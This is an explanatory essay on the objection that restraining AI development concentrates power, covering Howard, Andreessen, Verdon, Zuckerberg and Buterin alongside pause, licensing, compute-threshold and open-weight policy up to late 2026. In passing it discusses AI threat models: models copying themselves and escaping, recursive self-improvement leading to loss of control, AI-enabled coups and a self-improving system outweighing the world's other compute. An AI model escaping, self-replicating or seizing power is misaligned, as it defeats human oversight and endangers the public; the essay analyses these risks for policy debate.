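# The argument that slowing AI concentrates power

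## What the argument says and which proposals it opposes

The argument that slowing AI concentrates power is an objection to proposals to restrain AI development. Some people want to slow AI because they fear that a small group could use it to take power, for example in an AI-enabled coup, where AI does work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. The objectors share this fear but think that slowing AI would create such a group. They say that somebody has to run any restriction, and that the firms and officials who run it, or who hold permission under it, end up with a technology that everyone else lacks. They would rather make AI available to as many people as possible.

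The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the physicist Guillaume Verdon and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are the best-known people to make this argument. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote one of its fullest early statements. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that called for standards and licences for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

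### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models open source, though developers usually withhold the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given time.

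A customer of a service gets only part of what the model can do, while someone who holds the weights can also train the model further on new examples, study its internal workings and edit it directly. Howard bases his case on this difference. He argues that anyone with the full model has far more power than someone who uses it through a restricted service, and that the gap widens as models improve.

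Open release also has a drawback that his opponents stress. Anyone who can modify a model can remove its developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### A pause, a licence and a compute threshold

A pause is a temporary halt to training models beyond a set level, by agreement or by law. The best-known call for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the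 time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute added that it was not proposing a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

The letter also contains an argument about power. The signatories wrote that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they also asked for new regulatory authorities and tracking of large pools of computing power, the sort of institutions the objectors distrust.

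A licensing rule instead requires developers to get the government's approval to train or release certain models. It has no end date and stops only developers without that approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a rule to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman first recommends a regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later withdraw the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild.

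At the same hearing, Altman said a threshold for stricter regulation would be easiest to base on computing power. He preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Below the threshold, he said, startups, individual researchers and open-source developers should be free to continue under a lighter regime. Two years later he had changed his mind. At a hearing in May 2025, he and other executives urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong 2025, in *Transcript*). The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, noted that Altman now called mandatory government approval before release "disastrous".

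Compute controls limit or monitor the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. They appeal to regulators because frontier training needs a great deal of hardware in one place, and hardware is easier to count than ideas. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took the mildest form, a reporting requirement. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetical steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

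Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, so the two thresholds covered roughly the same kind of developer. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train a model. Even so, President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to his notice to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

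### Anthropic's post of June 2026

The idea of a pause came up again on 4 June 2026, this time from Anthropic, a frontier AI company. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They warned that AI systems might in time design their own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could raise the risk of people losing control of them.

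Much of the press treated the post as a demand for a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the company's solution as a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* was closer to the text: companies at the frontier should be ready to slow down. What Favaro and Clark wrote is that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They attached these conditions to any use of the option:

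- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had really stopped, and that no bad actor was using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret.
- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The means of verifying a slowdown do not yet exist, and Anthropic committed to researching them. The company said that if they did exist, it expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who carried on while the rest stopped could take the lead. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would achieve much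 less, since it would mainly change who is in front. They also thought a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Critics doubted Anthropic's motive. Outlook Business quoted David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, as telling the company "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Whatever the motive, the post concedes a point to the objectors, because a pause that somebody must adjudicate needs a gatekeeper.

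### The premises

Set out in steps, the counter-argument runs as follows.

1. Every control needs a gatekeeper, somebody who decides who may train, release or buy, and who checks that the others comply.
2. Gatekeepers and incumbents, the firms already established at the front of the market, shape the rules to suit themselves.
3. People outside the gate lose access to the most capable AI, or get only a restricted version of it.
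4. People inside it gain power that nobody outside can check.
5. Wide access prevents this, because no group then holds tools that the rest of society lacks.

Howard gives reasons for most of these premises. He argues that a licensing board would have the final say over who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, which would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world" and an attractive target for anyone able to capture it. He bases the third premise on the fact that the models are general-purpose tools, like a computer or a pen. No one can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to keep the full model away from the public and allow only a narrow service. He supports the fourth premise by describing a feedback loop in which people with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one faster,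 and so pull further ahead.

Howard also believes that such controls would not work, because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. He argues that the controls would still shut out the law-abiding public, while a large company or a state could afford a training run, which he estimated in 2023 would cost roughly $100 million, and a thief could steal the result. A rule that nobody could evade would be worse, in his view, because it would require surveillance of personal computers everywhere. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, made the same objection in its reply to Anthropic, writing that an effective pause "would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

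The argument also depends on controls making AI more concentrated than the market would anyway, and it is weaker here because the first four premises do not establish this on their own. Howard lists several forces that concentrate AI without regulation, among them Google's data, its own chips and data centres, and the feedback loop itself. Altman told the 2023 hearing that he expected only a "relatively small number of providers" at the frontier. The first four premises do not establish the fifth either, because a person could accept that licensing boards are dangerous and still doubt that publishing weights would keep anybody's power in check.

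The premises fit licensing closely but barely apply to a reporting duty like the one in Biden's order, which gave officials information but no veto. They apply more fully to reporting if one expects it to lead to a requirement to get permission.

### Three versions of the argument

People who make this argument fear different groups. The most common version is about companies and regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Marcus described this risk to the senators at the hearing where Altman proposed licences, warning of a system with so many burdens "that only the big players can do it". Altman agreed that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he proposed exempting smaller developers to address the worry. The exemption addresses only part of it, because a startup would still need a licence like theirs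 to build a rival to the leaders' best models. By 2025, however, Altman had come out against licensing, which counts against the simplest form of the company version, in which incumbents want licensing.

In a second version of the argument, the feared outcome is that government officials and a few developers share control of the strongest models out of public view, whether the companies cooperate willingly or are coerced. The Internet Governance Project warned of a "growing nexus" between frontier developers and US national security agencies. It recalled that the government had classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians.

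Supporters of this version could cite new events in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a classified test for frontier models and invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and short of licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits Sacks with keeping licensing out of the order because he feared regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need export licences for its two most advanced models, and the company cut off every customer to comply.

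The cut-off was brief, but OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the administration, and released them to the public after getting approval, Fortune (2026) reported in July. By September the White House had a review framework that it did not plan to publish, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman said that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill to give Washington formal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Because the firms under restraint were the incumbents, this looks more like officials and a handful of laboratories settling matters between themselves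 than like capture by companies.

The remaining version concerns the loss of open models as a counterweight, and it applies even if the regulator is honest and free of company influence. Such a regulator would still find an open-weight frontier model hard to approve, because users can remove the safeguards on which approval would depend. Biden's order mentioned that risk alongside the "substantial benefits to innovation" of publishing weights. A careful regulator might therefore allow closed frontier models and refuse open ones, and the public would lose its independent means of studying the strongest systems or defending itself with them. Howard thinks that society is safer when specialists in computer security and biological weapons can work with the full models and share what they find, since most people will use AI to create and to protect. Only permission to publish open models would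 answer this concern, because better rule-making could still lead to refusal.

### Opposing a pause and favouring open weights

People often hold these two positions together, but someone can hold either without the other. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the openly released image generator Stable Diffusion, and The Decoder lists him among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter. In 2025, Altman opposed mandatory approval while running a company whose strongest models were closed. A person might also want frontier training paused and the weights of existing models made public in the meantime.

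Howard opposes slowing AI and favours opening it up, yet in June 2026 he proposed a slowdown that would spread power. In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he said the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. The leader would then stop extending its lead, and the others could catch up. He meant the proposal as a rebuke to Anthropic, which by his account was using its best model for that research and had said it would sabotage others who tried.

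## The accelerationist case: Andreessen and Verdon

Andreessen and Verdon want AI to develop faster, which rules out a slowdown like the one Howard proposed in 2026. They expect competition to keep any one group from controlling AI. Andreessen argues mainly from economics and Verdon from physics, but both fear an alliance of large AI companies and the state.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the campaign for AI rules would end in a cartel.

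Andreessen compares the AI debate to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The ban benefited both "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who got rich by selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who really believe that it could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast in July 2023.

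Andreessen says the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. His argument about cartels could therefore hold even if AI is dangerous, but it does depend on the rules being captured. His one recent example of capture is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", he writes, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He does not say which provisions made them grow, or how large they would have become without the law.

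Andreessen also doesn't share the Baptists' fear of AI. He says AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error. He therefore doesn't have to weigh the risk of a cartel against the risk of losing control of AI, as someone who took both seriously would.

Andreessen accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI. He would rely on existing criminal law and on AI tools for defence, since he thinks only a world government watching every computer could stop the technology from spreading. He would let large companies build AI as fast as they can, but the government would not protect them from competition. Startups would get no government help, and open-source AI would face "no regulatory barriers".

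Andreessen's last proposal is for Western companies and governments to work "in concert" to achieve global dominance over China in AI. This is in tension with his other proposals, because he wants power spread among firms at home but concentrated in one group of countries. Close cooperation between governments and AI companies is also a likely way for the cartel he fears to form.

Andreessen answers the worry that the owners of AI will keep its benefits for themselves by arguing that they earn more by selling to everybody. Elon Musk would not be richer if he made cars only for himself, and Microsoft and Google were already letting people use strong models for free in Bing and Bard. But Howard would distinguish using a model through a service from having the model itself. The incentive to sell also weakens if exclusive use is worth more than the sale. A company might gain a great deal from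 being the only one with a model that can design its successor, whereas nobody gains much from being the only person with a car.

### What the manifesto adds

That October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) set out the wider beliefs behind the essay. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) criticised him for ignoring or belittling evidence of harm from technologies. Two of the manifesto's premises about markets matter for the argument about power.

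One argument is the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and a central planner cannot collect it. Prices convey this knowledge instead, because each price reflects what many buyers and sellers know. If Hayek is right, a licensing board would have trouble judging which models are worth their risks, since it would not know most of their uses. The argument is weaker for dangers to third parties, because a model's price reflects its value to the buyer but not the harm the buyer does to others with it.

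The other premise is that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Andreessen says a seller who neglects customers loses them unless something shields the seller from competition. He lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among his enemies. This premise would give a reason to expect AI to stay dispersed without controls, which Howard's argument lacked.

Frontier AI is a difficult case for the accelerationist argument. Training is expensive, and Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* adds that the expertise remains concentrated in a handful of companies. According to the essay, funding startups does not fix this because they rent cloud computing and models from the big technology companies, which often end up buying them. The essay proposes that the government build its own models, which would break the companies' hold by giving the state the larger role that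 Andreessen opposes.

Some evidence also supports Andreessen. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that people can run many free models themselves, the large ones on private clouds and the small ones on a laptop or phone. This calls into question the leading companies' enormous spending on data centres, and those companies might never be profitable. Competition can evidently hurt even firms with a huge head start. Running these models is cheap, but somebody still has to pay to train them and then choose to publish the weights.

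Andreessen's claim about markets therefore depends on open release, yet the manifesto never mentions open-source AI. His firm, a16z, has since given it a central place. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say that open tools will probably become the cornerstone of AI development by startups and researchers around the world, because they are cheap to obtain and easy to modify. As the title suggests, they care about which country supplies those tools as well as who can use them.

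In the manifesto, Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to society. This finding is about wealth, and people could receive nearly all the economic value of AI but still have no say over the few who control it.

### The meetings with Biden officials

In December 2024 Andreessen said on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that government officials had proposed the cartel themselves, in meetings in Washington earlier that year. By his account, members of the Biden administration told him not to fund AI startups, because two or three large companies would build AI under close government control. He objected that the mathematics was already public. They replied, he said, that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with AI.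 He cited the meetings as a reason he supported Trump.

If accurate, the account is better evidence than the Dodd-Frank example, because it concerns AI and the officials would have been describing the cartel as their aim. But it is one participant's recollection, told after he had taken the other side in an election. The administration's published policy, the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, was also much milder.

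### Verdon's argument from corrupted nodes

Guillaume Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which develops AI hardware. Through an anonymous X account, "Beff Jezos", he also co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that advocates faster technological progress under market competition. The Beff Jezos account is first on the list of "patron saints" at the end of Andreessen's manifesto.

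The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) begin with thermodynamics. Life captures energy to maintain and copy itself, and the *Notes* claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that do this well. They describe capitalism as a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The political argument rests on two more modest claims, one about variety and one about hierarchy, so a reader can take it seriously while rejecting the rest.

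The claim about variety comes from Fisher's theorem in genetics. As the notes give it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. To see why, suppose firm i has a share pᵢ of a market and grows at a fixed rate wᵢ, so that the average growth rate is w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. The firm's share then changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), and w̄ rises at the rate Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)², which is the variance in growth rates.

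More variety therefore means faster improvement, and Verdon concludes that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety. But in the same model, the fastest-growing firm's share rises towards 100% and the variance falls to zero. Competition reduces variety unless new firms keep entering, so the theorem does not show that a free market will stay decentralised.

In a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon argues that top-down control fails if the people at the top become corrupt. He compares society to a quantum computer, whose parts are so fragile that stray radiation can flip them. Engineers protect the information by spreading it over many parts, so that damage to a few does not destroy it. Verdon says people are unreliable too, since they "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", so if a few people control everything, corrupting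 them corrupts the whole system.

His example is OpenAI, where weeks earlier a few board members had dismissed Altman and nearly brought down the company. Someone else who worries about concentrated power could instead conclude that Altman had too much of it, because the board existed to check the company's leaders and he was back within days.

The arithmetic supports Verdon up to a point. Suppose one board controls AI and has a 10% chance of turning corrupt. If three independent boards decide by majority instead, the chance that corrupt boards control the decision falls to 2.8%. But if each board has a 60% chance of turning corrupt, switching from one board to three raises that chance from 60% to about 65%. Verdon describes the same kind of threshold in quantum computers, where adding parts that are too unreliable adds more errors than it removes.

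The analogy also assumes that one bad part can do only local damage. That is reasonable for a board that others can outvote, but less so for a weapon. If a thousand people hold a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in a thousand chance of using it that way, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Spreading AI out protects people much better from a tyrant than from a terrorist. Verdon's case depends on the tyrant being the greater danger, and he calls AI power in the hands of a very few one of the biggest existential risks.

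### The "government backed AI cartel" and Verdon's alternative

Verdon told Fridman he was worried that the interests of large AI companies and the government were becoming aligned. If the two grew too close, he said, they could form a "government backed AI cartel that could have absolute power over the people". Like Howard, he expects people to try to capture such a cartel, however good its first leaders are. He calls for "separation of AI and state" and rejects competition with other countries as a reason to keep AI behind closed doors.

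Verdon would rely on liability and the market instead of regulation. He says whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, which would lead customers to avoid unreliable systems and developers to make better ones. Fridman asked him about four measures that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended, including independent audits and a rule that a third of AI research money should go to safety. Verdon called the fixed share arbitrary. He thought auditing firms would appear without a law, because buyers would want proof of reliability.

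Liability deters a company only from harms it could afford to pay for. Verdon says the market will favour AI systems that "do what you want them to do", but a group planning an AI-enabled coup wants that too. A model could therefore succeed in the market and still be ideal for seizing power.

Verdon would also keep open models close behind the best closed ones, so that no market leader could get too far ahead and "every kid in their mom's basement" could use AI and contribute to research. He sees another weak point in the hardware supply chain, where anyone who captured one link would control the field. Nvidia dominates AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML supplies the machines for printing the most advanced ones. He concedes that AI is tending towards centralisation for now because of how developers train it and where the data and computing power are, so his own account includes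 a source of concentration other than regulation. He expects this trend to reverse as computing becomes compact enough to put everywhere, which is what he wants Extropic to achieve.

### What happens if one firm pulls away

Fridman said that both slowing down and speeding up could either centralise or decentralise power. He then asked about a company that makes a large leap, keeps the method secret and dominates the market. Verdon doubted this would happen, because he does not believe in a fast takeoff, a sudden and self-reinforcing jump in AI capabilities. He expects "one big exponential" instead.

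Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

Hyperbolic growth, which Verdon rules out, can turn a small lead into a very large one. In a simple case, capability x grows at the rate x², so something that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) after time t. If a follower starts at 1 and a leader at 1.1, then by t = 0.9 the follower has reached 10 and the leader 110. The 10% lead has become a factor of eleven, and an open model that started close behind can no longer act as a check on the leader. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that lets its owner find the remaining improvements before anybody else. Even exponential growth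 preserves the ratios only if everyone grows at the same rate.

Fridman pressed the point by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which nobody can build in a basement. Verdon answered that this was the world he was trying to avoid. Later he pointed out that Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral had all followed OpenAI and were competing with it. That was fair evidence in 2023 about companies whose researchers were human. It would stop being a good guide if AI designed its own successors, a possibility Anthropic warned about in June 2026.

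### Their financial interests

Both men stand to gain if governments follow their advice. Andreessen ends his 2023 essay by saying he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Rules that burden startups would lower the value of such investments. Verdon sells an alternative to the hardware supply chain he criticises, and benefits if demand for AI computing grows.

The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen questions his opponents' motives but never his own, even though he makes more money the more AI succeeds. The complaint is fair, since Andreessen suggests that anyone who receives a salary or grant for warning about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor who campaigns against regulation is one too. But Andreessen also writes that impugning people's motives is not enough and that both groups'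 arguments should be considered on their merits, and so should his. His financial interest doesn't make his claims about banks and markets false, but it is a reason to check them against other evidence.

### Buterin's objection

Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their fear of concentrated power, but he disagrees with their focus on speed. In *My techno-optimism*, a reply to the manifesto, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He claimed that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people have to choose them deliberately because the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to them.

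Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for words such as defensive and decentralised. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) describes it as speeding up technologies that improve defence more than the ability to do harm, and that disperse power instead of giving it to a small elite. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and cryptography that lets people prove something about their identity without revealing the rest. This addresses the weak point in the quantum analogy. If wide access makes an attack more likely, society needs defences that work against any attacker, and nothing in Verdon's theory ensures that the market will build those first.

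Vitalik Buterin and Verdon debated in an episode of the a16z crypto show, which a16z republished in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises Buterin's position as accelerating more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. According to MEXC's summary, Verdon answers that broad, competitive progress diffuses power faster than regulation or technical design can concentrate it. This is true only if followers catch up faster than leaders pull ahead.

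Buterin also said in the debate that it would be safer for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, to arrive in eight years than in four, according to a report carried by Coinlive. But Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reported that he disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders' call to halt the building of large data centres. His position shows that someone can want power dispersed, distrust a particular restriction and still prefer AI to come later. Andreessen and Verdon treat the first two views as reasons to go as fast as possible, but that step needs a separate argument.

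### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the bootlegger accusation against Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was pursuing regulatory capture by fear-mongering, and he blamed it for a wave of state AI laws that he said was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained why he found AI frightening.

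Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He said startups were among the company's most important customers, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good answer to Andreessen's version of the charge. His bootleggers want rules that keep newcomers out, and this law put its burdens on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The exemption is a less complete answer to the suspicion that public alarm will lead to stricter rules later, such as licences, which a company of Anthropic's size could get more easily than a challenger. To prove the charge, Sacks would need to show that the rules Anthropic supports burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself.

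## The open-source case: Zuckerberg and whether open models spread power

Verdon wanted open models to stay close behind the best closed ones, but someone has to pay to train them. For several years Meta funded open models on a larger scale than most other big American technology companies, and Zuckerberg became the best-known defender of open release. Both his argument and Meta's practice have changed since 2024.

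### The 2024 letter

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, and Zuckerberg explained why in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expects AI to develop the way operating systems did. Big technology companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. Linux was cheaper, and anyone could modify it. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals, and it now runs most cloud computing.

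The comparison with Linux is imperfect. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can fix the code and send the fix back for everyone to use, so Linux could improve through the work of many contributors. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read code, and a much better model usually requires another expensive training run, so Llama depended on Meta's willingness to keep paying.

Another argument for open models is that they make businesses less dependent on a single vendor, which can change a closed model, raise its price or withdraw it. A business that holds the weights can keep running its version on its own machines, without sending its data to anyone. The risk of losing access looked more realistic after June 2026, when Anthropic cut off customers to comply with US limits on its models. Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to favor open models, because Apple's rules had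 constrained Meta's apps for years and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI. Meta did not sell access to its models when he made this case, so it lost little by giving them away.

Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He thought closing the models would not keep them from hostile states, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" (quoted in Hasnain, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*). Closing them would therefore leave the best models with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities went without. This argument depends on poor security, since closing the models would keep adversaries out too if laboratories could protect their weights.

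Finally, Zuckerberg addresses misuse. He argues that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors. A criminal might use a model to look for flaws in a bank's software, but the bank could run many more copies and find the flaws first.

This step relies on large institutions staying stronger than everyone else, so people would have wide access to AI but not equal power. The extra computing power that helps a government stop a criminal would also help it overpower its own citizens, and a small group planning an AI-enabled coup might well control a large institution.

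### Meta's changes of policy

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that works for an individual, he suggested that Meta would be careful about what it made open source, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. On 8 April 2026 Meta announced the first model from its new AI division in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but did not release its weights.

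Meta changed course again on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, just over nine weeks later (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. But by then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two stronger models, which the company offered only through its own paid services. Meta now sells access to models, so the commercial reason for openness that Zuckerberg gave in 2024 is weaker.

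A counterweight that depends on voluntary release can therefore disappear when the developer's interests change. Meta could decline to publish a successor to Llama, and old models soon become much less useful as a check on new ones. Chinese companies filled much of the gap, but they could stop too. Alibaba has published the weights of some of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several others as available only through the company's service.

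### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, alongside Muse Glimmer. Concentrated power had been one of his several concerns in 2024 and was now the main one. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

Zuckerberg asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business. He argues that people and institutions with competing interests will check one another if they all have superintelligence. The most dangerous course, he thinks, is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

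The lawyer example works partly because both sides appear before the same judge under the same rules, which limits how much a litigant gains from being able to afford a thousand times as much legal research. A struggle for political or military power has fewer such limits.

The essay also relies on Meta's services much more than on open weights. Zuckerberg promises everyone a free or affordable personal agent, with an auction for people who want more computing power. A planned private mode would prevent Meta from seeing users' information, but users would still depend on Meta to run the agent, a kind of access Howard considers inadequate. On open models, Zuckerberg commits only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

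Some of his proposals would strengthen the alliance between laboratories and government that Verdon fears. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with technical staff, so it can secure critical systems early. He also supports keeping export controls on chips, a form of compute control, because they slow foreign laboratories.

The essay's hardest case is an AI system that improves itself. Zuckerberg writes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power, it would slightly outweigh the other 99%. He hopes that several laboratories would reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta, its rivals and the cloud companies to build enough data centres to compete in self-improvement while reserving most of their capacity for people's own goals. The balance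 of power would then depend on a few large companies keeping that commitment, and publishing the weights of older models would do little to enforce it.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, rejected the whole approach. He called Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to facilitate a pause (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg responds to fears of losing control by arguing that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they can trust them, so mass adoption would mean that developers had solved the problem. But adoption would show only that people trust their agents, and they could be mistaken.

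### Advocates without a frontier model to sell

Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who write the newsletters Interconnects and Interconnected, argue for open models but do not have a frontier laboratory's interests. They feared that Washington would restrict or ban open models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), they describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that is rapidly concentrating power, and write that open-weight models have been "the only counterweight" for startups, educational institutions and businesses that want an alternative.

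Their example is Anthropic's policy, which Howard also criticised, of weakening its best model for customers who used it to improve someone else's model. A developer can weaken a model that people use through its service, but not one whose weights they run themselves. They also argue that restricting open models because many come from China would backfire, since other countries would keep using the Chinese ones and American startups would lose a cheap input.

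Lambert and Xu cite two examples from software: Linux, which challenged Windows, and Android, which spread before the iPhone could control the market. Android also shows how a company can give away code and still control distribution. Phone makers could use the code freely, but they wanted Google's app store, and Google attached terms to it. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for the conditions it had imposed on phone makers and network operators.

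### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

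Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open model. The gap stays small only if developers keep releasing better open models.

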